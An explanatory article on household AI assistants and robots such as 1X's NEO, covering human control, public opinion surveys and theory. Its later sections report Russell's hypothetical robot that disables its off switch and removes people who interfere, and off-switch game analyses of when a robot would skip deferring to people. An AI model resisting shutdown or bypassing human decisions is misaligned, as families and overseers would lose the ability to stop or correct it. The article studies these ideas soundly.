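# Household AI assistants: dangers to families and human control

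## What household AI assistants do, and what human control of them means

A household AI assistant is a speaker, app, software agent or robot that uses artificial intelligence to answer questions, run devices or do chores in a home. The most familiar kind is the voice speaker, such as Amazon's Echo, which runs the assistant Alexa. A person says a wake word and asks for a song, a timer or the weather. Early voice speakers matched requests to a fixed list of commands, so they could act on "turn off the kitchen light" but usually not on "it's too bright in here."

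Newer household assistants use language models, which are AI systems trained on text that interpret requests and write replies or device commands. Amazon began moving Alexa onto such models in 2025 under the name Alexa+, and Google began replacing the older assistant on its home speakers with Gemini for Home the same year. Both still play music, set timers, answer questions, and control lights, locks and thermostats. They can also handle loosely worded requests, follow a conversation over several turns, and turn a spoken description into a standing routine. What either can do in a particular home depends heavily on what somebody has connected to it.

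An agent goes further, planning and carrying out several steps by itself to reach a goal someone gave it. It often needs no new device, only logins. Axios' *AI moves into family life*, from July 2026, mentions Jesse Genet, a former startup chief executive with seven children in a blended family, whose agents shop for groceries, help run the homeschooling schedule and handle legal and financial paperwork.

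Other household assistants can move. Most are robot vacuums, but a few companies now sell or test humanoid robots for the home. The one with the most public detail is NEO, from the American company 1X. It is five and a half feet tall, weighs 66 pounds, has a soft body, and costs $20,000 or $499 a month.

Smart speakers are much more common than household robots that move around. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 35% have a smart speaker. For devices with AI features, the shares were 18% for doorbells, 13% for robot vacuums and 11% for thermostats. These smaller figures are less reliable because respondents judged for themselves whether their vacuum or thermostat had AI features, and not everyone will know. They also count only adults who say they have a device, not the children and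 visitors around it.

### From a spoken request to a locked door

Suppose someone in the hall says to a speaker: make the house ready for bed.

The speaker's microphone is already on, and a small program inside the speaker checks the sound for the wake word. Once it detects the word, a typical speaker sends the recording that follows to the company's servers, where speech-recognition software turns it into text. The language model receives that text along with a list of the devices in the home, their current state and perhaps a record of earlier evenings. "Ready for bed" names no device, so the model has to infer which devices to change and how. It might write four commands to turn off the downstairs lights, lock the front door, lower the heating to 17 degrees and turn on the alarm. Ordinary software checks each command against the permissions before passing it on. These are standing settings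 that determine which devices and data the assistant can use and which actions it can take. The lock turns its bolt and sends back a confirmation.

The model can easily go wrong when it fills in the meaning of a request. The person in the hall said only five or six words, and the model inferred the rest. The four commands are a reasonable reading of the request, but they are wrong if a teenager is still out without a key or a grandmother upstairs needs her room warm, even if nothing malfunctions.

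People can intervene at several points. They can mute the microphone. The account holder, the household member whose login sets the permissions, can remove the assistant's access to the front door lock, so that it can't unlock the door however the request is worded. The assistant can ask for approval, a person's explicit yes, before it moves the bolt. Somebody can say "stop" or turn the lock by hand. Afterwards, the app may show what happened and offer to reverse it. The device may also contain an independent limit, such as a thermal cut-out in a heater, that works whatever the assistant commands.

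Undoing an assistant's action helps more in some cases than in others. If the assistant turns off the lights, someone can turn them back on immediately. If it leaves a door unlocked overnight, locking the door in the morning doesn't help when someone has already come in. Payments and sent messages are more like the unlocked door, because reversing them later may not undo the harm.

When the assistant is a robot, a request can also lead to physical movement. In 1X's NEO, according to the trade publication The Robot Report, a language model outside the robot handles voice and predicts what the speaker wants, while Redwood, 1X's own movement model, runs on a processor in the robot's body. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the company's launch post, lists turning off the lights at night among the things NEO does from its first day. The bedtime request could therefore send a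 66-pound robot across a dark landing, where it could fall down the stairs or hit the cat.

### Four degrees of automation

Assistants also differ in how much they may do without a person. With the front door, an assistant can suggest, by announcing that the door is unlocked and leaving someone to lock it. It can act after approval, by asking "Shall I lock the front door?" and waiting for a yes. It can act unless stopped, by announcing that the door will lock in one minute and locking it if nobody objects. Or it can act alone, by locking the door every night at eleven with no announcement.

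In a home, an assistant that needs approval before acting is very different from one that acts unless stopped. If nobody responds, the first does nothing and the second goes ahead, and people in a household often don't respond because they are asleep, out or hard of hearing.

These degrees describe particular actions better than whole products. One assistant may switch lamps on and off by itself, ask before it buys anything, and only suggest changes to the heating. An action can also move from one degree to another without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a person may set up a routine but have forgotten it a year later, when a lodger has moved in. The assistant is then in effect acting alone on someone who never heard of the routine. Broad requests have a similar but smaller effect, because someone who says yes to "make the house ready for bed" may never have pictured some of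 the steps it covers.

### Who holds control

Human control in a home means that the people who live there can direct an assistant, limit it, see what it did, and stop it or undo its actions. People can easily have some of these powers without the others. Someone who schedules a robot's chores for the afternoon and leaves for work has directed it, and may have limited it, but is in a poor position to stop it. If an assistant keeps a complete log but has no stop button, the household can review what it did but can't interrupt it.

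Different people in the home also hold different powers. The account holder usually has all four. Other adults can generally direct the assistant by speaking to it, but the settings and history are behind someone else's login. Children can often direct a speaker too, but can rarely limit one. Much depends on where they use it. The developmental psychologist Anne Maheux told Axios that an AI device in an open kitchen differs from a chatbot that a child uses alone in a bedroom. Guests can usually only ask their host to switch the assistant off, if they know it is there. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence told Axios that when one person starts using AI at home, its presence affects everyone in the household.

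Two other parties, both outside the household, can affect the assistant or its data. The maker writes the software, can change it overnight with an update, and often runs the servers the assistant needs to work. An outsider may gain access by stealing a password or by prompt injection, which is text, sound or images that an assistant wrongly treats as instructions from its user. Some outsiders can get access lawfully. In TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), the technology lawyer Kathleen McGee points out that a subpoena or search warrant can be used to obtain data that an owner believed to be private.

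An assistant can therefore be wholly under the control of a person, such as someone in an office in another state, without being under human control in the sense that matters to a family.

The strongest form of the fear about household assistants is that families could gradually lose these powers. A family could hand over one small task after another, each for a good reason, to a system that controls its locks, has access to its money and keeps a record of its private conversations, until nobody at home can check the system's work or manage without it. Whoever controls the system, whether a company, a controlling spouse or an intruder, would then have power over people in their own home. So would the system itself if it pursued a goal that nobody meant to build in.

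People who see the household assistant as a tool reply that it is an appliance with a better interface. It can reach only what someone has connected to it, within permissions someone has set, and people can switch it off. They say its errors are the kind of fault engineers have already reduced in boilers, lifts and cars, and that it gives more independence every day to a person who cannot easily cross the room to a light switch.

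The two views are compatible on today's smart speakers, but they differ on whether the household will keep the four powers as assistants move from suggesting actions to taking them on their own.

### The NEO robot and the worker behind it

NEO is a good test of these distinctions because who controls it changes during an ordinary afternoon. 1X writes on its product page, *NEO*, that the robot "works autonomously by default", that early owners get "basic autonomy", and that its abilities grow with use. For a chore that NEO can't do on its own, the owner can schedule a session in which a company worker sees through the robot's cameras and steers it from elsewhere. 1X calls this Expert Mode.

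Jang and colleagues promise modest functions from the first day: opening doors for guests, fetching items and switching off lights. They also advertise laundry folding and shelf tidying, but don't make clear how much of this the robot does unaided at delivery. In Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, rules out anything hot, sharp or very heavy for now. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report from 2026, adds that 1X blocks cooking entirely at the start.

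Early demonstrations depended almost entirely on human operators. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, first published in October 2025, reports that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a trial with a Wall Street Journal reporter. SMARTmania, describing what is probably the same trial, reports that NEO took over a minute to bring a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and nearly fell while closing the dishwasher. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset steered the robot during all of these tasks.

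In January 2026, 1X presented a model that first generates a short video of how a task should look and then converts the video into movements. The company press release *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*, carried by AAP, claims that in the company's own demonstrations NEO ironed a shirt, opened a sliding door and brushed a person's hair without any examples of those tasks in its data. SMARTmania notes that the robot still had trouble pouring and that five seconds of movement took twelve seconds of computing.

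As 1X describes them, the rules for remote operation give the owner a fair amount of control. According to SMARTmania, the operator, an employee in the United States, can connect only at a time the owner has set, and only after the owner admits them by voice or phone. Lit rings where the robot's ears would be change colour while the operator is connected, so anyone in the room can see that a person is steering it. The owner can mark rooms as off limits, and 1X promises to blur people in the picture, though not objects such as letters on a table. The owner can also refuse to let 1X use data from the home to improve the robot.

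It is unclear whether the robot can enter forbidden rooms when nobody is controlling it remotely. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes these rooms as closed to the robot under remote control, whereas SMARTmania writes that the robot stays out of them altogether, so a bathroom protected this way goes uncleaned. The difference matters to owners who want the robot to clean the bathroom without giving a stranger access to it.

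These promises also favour the account holder. A guest can see the coloured rings but cannot end the session in the app. 1X also lets owners pilot NEO themselves, from anywhere in the world, with a phone and a headset. An owner away on business can therefore steer the robot and its camera through rooms where the rest of the family is living. Some families will like this very much, but others will find it much more worrying than having a stranger at 1X operate the robot.

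A product-liability litigator wrote in a July 2026 article on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' writing, that the NEO robot ships at roughly 60 to 70% autonomy and that a human operator in California supplies the remaining 30 to 40%. The article gives no source for these figures, and it is unclear what they measure. Counting chores, hours or individual movements would give very different percentages for the same robot.

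1X's launch post and product description don't give this percentage. They describe a robot that does what it knows on its own, with a person helping when it doesn't know how. Notebookcheck's *1X NEO* reported on 13 May 2026 that 1X had still not specified which functions would run fully autonomously at launch. The percentage is also hard to credit as a measurement from customers' homes, because few customers, if any, would have had the robot. Notebookcheck expected the first private US customers to have theirs by the end of 2026, and Oitzman, in a trade-press report on the company's new factory, found that its output was going to research and internal home tests. The percentage may be an estimate, or a remark by someone at the company that was later repeated without attribution. The claim is unconfirmed, though nothing from 1X disproves it.

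Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X* summarises a podcast interview in which Børnich conceded that customers who want everything to work perfectly from day one should expect some remote operation. He said that an operator steps in when the autonomous model fails, and that remote operation will never disappear, partly because it is useful in itself. For example, he uses a NEO to attend meetings while travelling. Each intervention also produces training data, which gives 1X a commercial reason to want operators involved for now. A commentator in The Robot Report argues that the company should go further and sell NEO mainly as a robot that remote workers control to do housework. A household that bought such a robot would worry less about what an AI might do, but would face the older worry about whom to let into the house.

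## What surveys say people fear and want

Few people have lived with a robot like NEO or let an agent run their household, so most answer survey questions about such assistants from imagination. What they imagine still affects what they buy, what they connect and what rules they want.

The most detailed recent survey on control at home is from Germany. In June and July 2026, interviewers for Bitkom, the country's digital industry trade association, telephoned 1,159 people aged 16 and over, read them statements, and asked whether each one applied. *Smart Home 2026*, a set of slides by Bitkom's managing director (Rohleder, 2026), presents the results, which have a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

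| Statement (translated from German) | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| AI can make energy use in the household more efficient | 63% |
| I want an AI that helps me organise the household | 42% |
| The law should regulate smart-home applications more strictly | 42% |
| Handing over control to AI in a smart home frightens me | 40% |
| With AI in the smart home, I fear losing control of my home | 38% |
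| I would like to live in a completely AI-controlled house | 32% |
| AI has no business in one's own home | 27% |
| I want AI to run smart-home devices by itself | 24% |

About four in ten Germans are uneasy about handing over or losing control. The two statements about fear describe different events, since residents hand over control by choice but can lose it against their will. However, the results for the two are too close to tell apart, and many respondents may not have noticed the difference.

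The answers about what people want are harder to reconcile. Of the respondents, 32% liked the idea of a completely AI-controlled house, but only 24% wanted AI to run the devices by itself, as it presumably would in such a house. At least 8% must therefore have agreed with the first statement but not the second. Perhaps the house makes people think of comfort, while the words "by itself" make them notice that no human is involved. The gap is larger between the 42% who wanted help organising the household and the 24% who wanted AI to operate it alone. Many people seem happy with an assistant that suggests things but not with one that acts without them.

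For some users, smart-home technology is a way to keep control. 40% of smart-home users aged 65 and over told Bitkom that they use it to live independently in their own home for longer, compared with 8% of users of all ages.

### What a body adds

Bitkom also asked Germans whether they could imagine using a humanoid robot at home, and 48% said they could while 47% said they could not. More people were firmly opposed (27% answered "no, under no circumstances") than firmly in favor (18% answered "yes, definitely"). Bitkom's press release *Smart Home* (2026) reports that 53% would worry about handing over control in their own home through a humanoid robot, and 46% would find having one there creepy.

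More people expressed fear or worry about giving up control to a humanoid robot (53%) than to AI in a smart home (40%). This suggests that a body makes people more afraid of giving up control, though some of the 13-point difference may come from the wording, and the survey doesn't show how much. The earlier statement, about smart homes, used the German word *Angst* (fear), while the one about robots used *Sorge* (worry), which is easier to admit to.

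There are good reasons to expect a real difference between robots and speakers, though. A robot can block a doorway, drop a pan or follow someone upstairs, and a speaker can't. *Responsible Personalisation*, a July 2026 review of research on robots that adapt to their users, argues that behaviour people find merely helpful in a chatbot can carry more authority and persuasive power when a robot does it in the same room. People also seem more comfortable with robots that keep their distance. *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* (Capelouto, 2026) reports a US survey in which most people were comfortable with robots in a shop's stock room, but only 39% were comfortable with them at the self-checkout.

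In *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, presented in August 2025, Radka, Layne and Cakmak of the University of Washington tried to separate attitudes to the humanoid shape from attitudes to the job. They ran two online studies, with 40 and 36 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw pairs of AI-generated pictures of an older person receiving help with eight tasks, including dressing, taking medicine, climbing stairs and doing laundry. One picture in each pair showed a humanoid helper, and the other showed a machine built for that task, such as a stairlift or a robot vacuum.

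Most participants preferred the special-purpose machine for medicines, stairs, vacuuming and getting around. The humanoid did better for dressing, and in the second study also for cooking and laundry. When the first group chose between owning one humanoid and owning several specialised machines, 45% chose the machines and 37.5% the humanoid. In the second group, 58% chose the machines and about 37% the humanoid, and roughly one person in five found humanoids unacceptable overall.

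In their comments, participants worried that a humanoid carrying someone upstairs might trip, run out of battery or obey a hacker. Several disliked the robot's blank black face, which reminded one of them of a security camera. On average, participants were neutral on whether a robot's help would reduce their sense of control, except when a humanoid was feeding them. This is much milder than the German result, but the researchers had asked participants to assume that the robots were "extensively tested" and approved by the FDA, the American regulator of food, drugs and medical devices. Several participants said they felt safe because of that approval. The ratings therefore describe attitudes to a robot that has passed an official inspection, and as far as the public record shows, no humanoid on sale for the home has passed one.

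### How much independence people would give a robot

Another University of Washington team asked how much control people want over particular chores. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, showed 21 participants a video of Stretch, a household robot that looks nothing like a person. They then described four versions of it:

- a fully autonomous robot that runs the manufacturer's program and can start chores unasked;
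- a robot that learns chores from the owner's demonstrations and then does them by itself;
- a robot that a hired professional steers from elsewhere;
- a robot that the owner steers, from any location.

For each version, participants rated six statements from 1 to 5, on topics such as control, predictability and responsibility. The average rating measured their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. Because this is only a feeling, an owner could feel fully in charge of a robot that often gets things wrong.

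The researchers fitted a statistical model to the ratings. In this model, the robot that the owner steers scores 3.4. The robot that the owner has taught scores 0.9 lower, at 2.5, because it acts autonomously. The robot steered by a hired operator scores 2.0 lower, at about 1.4, but if the participant trusts the operator, the score rises by 1.25 points to 2.6. The fully autonomous robot is also programmed by a third party, so both deductions apply, but they partly overlap and it scores 1.5 rather than 0.5.

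By this measure, people lose less of their sense of control when a robot acts by itself than when a stranger is involved. NEO's autonomous mode and its remote operation by 1X closely resemble the two versions that scored lowest.

However, some of the taught robot's advantage may come from participants being able to override it. Yang and colleagues told participants that they could take over the robot they had taught at any time with a controller, but mentioned no controller for the fully autonomous one. The researchers also counted the manufacturer as a third party, which is reasonable, but people may feel differently about a company that wrote some software than about a worker looking at their kitchen.

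Participants then ranked the four versions for household scenarios, six of which the researchers analysed. For watering plants and fetching the mail, most people preferred one of the two autonomous robots. For feeding the dog or playing board games with an ill mother, they most often wanted to steer the robot themselves. They disagreed about the second-best choice, and some compared the hired operator to a pet sitter. For making a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly chose to steer the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last. They also wanted to be more involved when a robot was helping than when a person was.

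This pattern is sensible, and it supports approval before risky actions more than before trivial ones. But the researchers recruited only 21 people, all at a university and all between 18 and 34, and 18 of them were women.

Larger polls show a similar order of preference in less detail. YouGov polled 1,247 American adults online in January 2025 and found that 38% were interested in a robot for household tasks. Interest was higher among people aged 18 to 34 (52%) than those 55 and over (26%). By task, 93% wanted help with cleaning floors, 87% with dishes, 86% with laundry and 55% with caring for children or older people.

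YouGov doesn't state who answered the question about tasks. It was probably only people interested in having a robot, since 93% wanted one to clean their floors but only 38% of all adults are interested in having one. If so, about 21% of American adults would want a robot's help with care. Bitkom found a similar share in Germany, where about 26% of everyone surveyed would use a humanoid to support people who need care or supervision. That is 55% of those who could imagine having one. In that group, 60% would use it for cooking and 87% for tidying.

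Neither poll has a separate figure for children. YouGov combined them with older people, although a parent might accept a robot that lifts a grandfather from his chair and refuse one that puts a toddler to bed. In an earlier survey, AI experts in Britain and Japan expected care to be harder to automate than housework, mostly for non-technical reasons, according to *Does more AI mean fewer chores*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service. They doubted that society would accept machines minding children, and they mentioned child development and privacy.

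### Personal data and the people in charge of it

A household that distrusts its AI assistant can keep it from controlling the stove, but it can do little about recordings already on a company's servers. It has to rely on the company and its regulators to handle those recordings properly, and Americans have little confidence in either.

In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of US adults expect growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure. Only 3% expect it to become more secure, while 10% expect little difference and 16% aren't sure. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% in 2024 to 67%, while the share with little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly stayed at 59%.

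Part of this distrust probably depends on who is in office. Between 2024 and 2026, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of people who lacked confidence in the government's regulation of AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The expectation about personal data is more relevant to the home, but Pew asked about AI in general, and respondents may have been thinking of a bank or a hospital.

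Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over), but in YouGov's poll younger people were also the most likely to want the robot. Buying an assistant is therefore poor evidence that the buyer trusts it.

### Why fear is not a measure of harm

A good survey can show how many people are worried, what they want an assistant to do and on what terms they might accept it, but not how often assistants hurt anyone. Finding that out requires testing the devices or counting what has gone wrong in real homes.

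Bitkom's data show that people's fears can differ greatly from users' experience. Among Germans who don't use smart-home devices, 59% gave fear of hackers as a reason. Among the 322 users whose devices had failed in the past year, 85% blamed the internet connection and nobody blamed a hacker. These answers don't rule out hacking, because an intruder who quietly watches a camera causes no outage, and respondents could only report attacks they knew about.

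Small changes in wording also affect what the public hears. When Süddeutsche Zeitung, a Munich newspaper, reported Bitkom's results, the worry about *handing over* control to a humanoid became a fear of *losing* it. The change may not matter much, judging by the nearly identical results for AI in a smart home, but Bitkom never asked people whether they feared losing control to a robot. Some polls are much less rigorous. Hughes-Castleberry, in *'Maybe robots can maintain houseplants'*, reports a Live Science reader poll in which 42% chose "take my chores, please" and 36% said they didn't trust a robot with their dishes or data. The poll counted only readers who chose to vote, and its "no" answer combined dishes and data, so it didn't fit people who trusted a robot with one but not the other.

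Sponsors have their own interests, and they can influence a survey's questions and headline more easily than its counts. Bitkom represents companies that sell smart-home technology and published its survey shortly before IFA, Berlin's consumer electronics fair. Its press release opens with the 48% who can imagine having a humanoid at home, but also includes the 53% who worry about control. Pew has less obvious reason to favour either answer because its main funder is a charitable foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026). Hexagon, which sells measurement and automation technology, paid for a survey of 9,000 adults and 9,000 children in nine countries. Compare the Cloud's *Hexagon study finds 86% of adults want clear robot rules* reports consistent resistance to robots in care roles, a result that is more convincing because Hexagon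 had no obvious reason to want it.

Experience with robots may matter more than any of this, but it doesn't always make people more comfortable. In Hexagon's survey, 30% of British adults had met a robot and 32% would be comfortable with one at home, according to CXM's *UK Workers Want Robots in the Workplace for Heavy Lifting, Not Caregiving*. In China the figures were 75% and 63%, though the two countries differ in many other ways, so experience may not explain the gap. TechRadar's *Robots and data centers face stiff resistance in Britain* adds that fear often fades once people meet a robot, particularly a small one. But Radka and colleagues found the opposite reaction in a panel of six people with disabilities who already used robots at home. All six said they would not want a humanoid's help with everyday tasks.

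Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, asked 200 American adults about chatbots and robots that, for example, raise the alarm when an elderly parent falls. Participants were much more likely to be glad that such a service existed for others than to seek it out for themselves. Bitkom asked whether people could "in principle" imagine using a humanoid, which is closer to asking whether they are glad it exists than whether they would seek one out. Its figure of 48% is therefore probably well above the share who would actually let one into their home.

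Respondents in all these surveys answered as individuals, but everyone in a household has to live with its robot. If German couples formed at random, about 45% would include one person who could imagine having a humanoid at home and one who could not. Partners tend to think alike, so the true share is probably lower. None of the surveys covered what happens when partners disagree.

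## Theoretical arguments for and against the fear of losing control

Theorists were debating whether people could lose control of robots years before robots like NEO went on sale. Some hold that a robot is a tool, so control stays with the people who own and build it. Others hold that a capable machine with a badly chosen goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody had programmed it to preserve itself.

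### Robots as property

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson defended the tool view in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). By "slaves" she meant "servants you own", and she held that such servants are not persons. She argued that because people design, make, own and operate robots, people determine the robots' goals, either directly or by choosing how the robots learn. If a robot does damage, in her view, the fault lies with its operator, or with the manufacturer if it was badly made, as with any other tool.

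Bryson worried more about people giving up responsibility than about machines taking control. Her example was an unstaffed railway station, where nobody is there to apologise or find passengers a taxi to the airport when a train fails to make its scheduled stop. At home, she feared that people would give robots time and affection that they would otherwise give each other. She wanted builders to avoid human shapes where possible and let owners see the robot's program as well as its conversational side. She also wanted them to continuously back up the robot's memory at another site, so that nobody would hesitate to leave it in a burning building. That last recommendation looks worse now, because one of people's main worries is that recordings of their homes are kept on somebody else's server.

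In September 2010, Bryson and others met at a retreat run by two British research councils and wrote five rules, which Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, later published formally. They rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws because those laws address robots, and only people can be held to a law. Their own rules address the people who design, sell and use robots:

- Don't design robots as weapons, except for national security.
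- Design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
- Make robots safe and secure, like other products.
- Don't use the illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users.
- Make it possible to find out who is responsible for any robot.

A few parts of the commentary apply the rules to homes. A parent who buys a robot to play with a child is responsible for supervising the child's use of it. Designers might provide off-switches to protect people's privacy and their control over their own lives. The group also deleted a phrase that would have let makers and owners build in "self defence", because they thought no robot should be armed to protect itself. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016), Bryson recalled striking agreement among the academics that the greatest moral hazard was the charisma of robots and people's eagerness to identify with them,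 which they thought companies and governments could exploit.

These are sensible rules about who should be responsible for a robot, but they are no basis for predicting what it will do. A family can own a robot and know whom to sue, and the robot can still flood the kitchen. Bryson's "we" also covers people with different interests. She writes that we determine a robot's goals, but it is mostly the manufacturer who does so, while the family has to live with the results.

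### High automation with high control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, defends the tool view with a design argument. Engineers had long ranked automation on a single scale, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts without human input, so more automation always meant less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, puts automation and human control on separate axes, so a machine can be highly automated and still give people a high degree of control.

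He uses several household examples. A resident can see the room temperature on a thermostat, change the setting and hear the heating come on, and the thermostat holds that temperature by itself. A dishwasher runs its own cycle, but the user can stop it to add a plate. He also discusses a pump that gives a patient painkillers. In the design he recommends, the patient squeezes a trigger for more, software chooses the dose using data about the patient and the disease, and a limit prevents an overdose.

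Shneiderman thinks people can have too much control as well as too little. For example, a self-cleaning oven prevents the cook from opening its door above 600 degrees Fahrenheit. His example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers were so sure of an automatic system that they left it out of the pilots' manual. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a restatement of his framework, repeats both warnings. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds the example of trading software that can destabilise a market before any trader has time to use their authority to intervene.

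Shneiderman's examples show that high automation and high human control can go together in familiar appliances such as thermostats, but they don't show that an assistant which has to guess what people mean will combine them too. A thermostat is an easy case because its goal is a number, so a resident who sets it to 19 degrees has specified exactly what it should do. "Make the house ready for bed" has no such number. Shneiderman places complex, poorly understood tasks at the research frontier, and he calls for objective measures of control that nobody has yet developed.

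### Russell's coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, starts from the difficulty of giving a machine the right goal. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he imagined a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, so it is more likely to succeed if it disables its off switch and gets rid of anyone who might interfere. Nobody has to program an instinct for survival, because almost any goal gives the robot the same reason to keep running.

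In print and in talks, Russell has also told a story about a family. In the version reported by Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)*, a domestic robot looking after hungry children finds the fridge empty and notices the cat. If its goal covers nutrition but not what the cat means to the family, it cooks the cat.

The cat and coffee examples illustrate different dangers. To cook the cat, a robot needs only an incomplete goal and the ability to use a knife and a stove. To disable its off switch, it must also understand that the switch exists and that somebody may use it, and be able to interfere. Many household machines meet none of these conditions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, points out that a Roomba robot vacuum has no goal and follows a procedure that its designers expect to clean the floor. If a kitten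 has made a mess on the carpet, the vacuum will spread it, but it won't resist a person who tries to stop it.

A common reply to Russell is that people can just switch the machine off. In a set of slides, he answers that a superintelligent machine would surely have thought of that. This is a good argument against relying on the off switch in every case, but it applies only if the machine is superintelligent. Russell also describes a strong commercial pressure to make domestic robots safe. He writes that if one of them cooked one cat, the whole industry would go out of business.

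Russell and Bryson agree more than their titles suggest. Russell's first principle for safe machines is that a machine should have no purpose of its own beyond realising human values, and Bryson could easily accept this. They differ on how hard it is to achieve. Bryson treats it as settled because people make robots, while Russell considers it an unsolved engineering problem because people can't write down everything they care about. Owning a robot doesn't solve that problem, and I find nothing else in Bryson's chapter that does.

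### The off-switch game

Russell's proposed solution is to make the robot unsure of what people want. He and three colleagues worked out the consequences in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), using a simple mathematical model. The robot in the model tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is.

Suppose such a robot is tidying a kitchen and finds a pile of papers. Let U be the value to the family of throwing them away, compared with leaving them alone. The robot estimates a 90% chance that the papers are rubbish, in which case U = +10, and a 10% chance that they include something important, such as a signed school form, in which case U = −20. It can throw the papers away, switch itself off, or defer by asking a person and obeying the answer. For now, assume that the person always judges correctly.

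| Robot's choice | Papers are rubbish (90%) | Papers matter (10%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them away without asking | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | +10 | 0 | 9 |

The first average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The average for deferring is 0.9 × 10 = 9, because in the bad case the person says no and prevents the loss of 20. The difference of 2 is that loss multiplied by its 10% chance.

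The same reasoning works for any action. Acting is worth E[U], the average of U over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, and switching off is worth 0. A person who judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring gives the larger of U and 0, which is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, deferring is at least as good as either alternative. If the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, deferring is strictly better.

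A robot that reasons this way has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because when someone presses the switch, the robot learns that the action was a bad idea. A random power cut gives it no such information. If a faulty plug cut the power half the time, waiting would be worth only 3.5, half the value of acting, and the robot would do better to fix the plug. So the result depends on the robot treating the person's decision as evidence about what the person wants.

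### When deferring stops paying

If the robot is certain that the papers are rubbish, acting is worth 10 and deferring to a perfect judge is also worth 10, so the robot gains nothing by asking. If the person makes a mistake one time in twenty, deferring is worth only 9.5, and the robot should go ahead without asking. *The Veto Variable* (2026) bases the case for fearing resistance on such machines, which treat their goal as settled and human intervention as mere interference. A robot can also be certain and wrong, and throw away a school form by mistake.

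Designers could respond by making robots less certain, since an overconfident robot is hard to correct, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with too little confidence is ineffective. In their simulations, value fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is a concern for kitchen robots because they would have many.

People also make mistakes. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not the papers matter. Deferring is then worth

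0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e.

This is greater than 7 only while e is below 2/11, or about 18%. If the person errs more often than that, the robot would do better on average by not asking. The limit falls as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the papers are rubbish, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so an error rate of about 2% cancels the benefit of asking.

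In the original example, human errors reduce the value of deferring by 11e, of which 9e comes from refusing to let the robot throw away real rubbish and only 2e from letting it throw away something important. If a person says yes to everything, deferring is worth exactly 7, the same as acting alone. By this calculation, the robot loses nothing by asking such a person, but the family gains no protection.

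Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot shouldn't defer to everyone. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't give the child an off switch. They add that this wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the exception depends on the passenger's judgement. They also model people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which is more realistic than a fixed error rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

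*The Veto Variable* cites work by Milli and colleagues, including Russell, which found that a robot with a good understanding of an imperfect person's preferences can serve that person better by acting on them than by obeying literal orders. This may well be true, but an overconfident robot would conclude the same thing, and a family has no easy way to tell whether its robot has that understanding or is overconfident.

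Asking also takes people's time. In the example, deferring to a perfect judge is worth 2 more than acting, so it stops being worthwhile if the burden of the interruption on the family exceeds 2. Asking about every envelope would soon exceed that. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a related problem, in which the person has to send the robot a message and the burden of sending it changes the best strategy.

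### Robots that know things people don't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that a robot may do better by avoiding the off switch even when the person is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome.

In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code that matches the operating system scores +3 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. Running 2.0 code on version 1.0 crashes the computer and scores −5, while running 1.0 code on version 2.0 only fails and scores −1.

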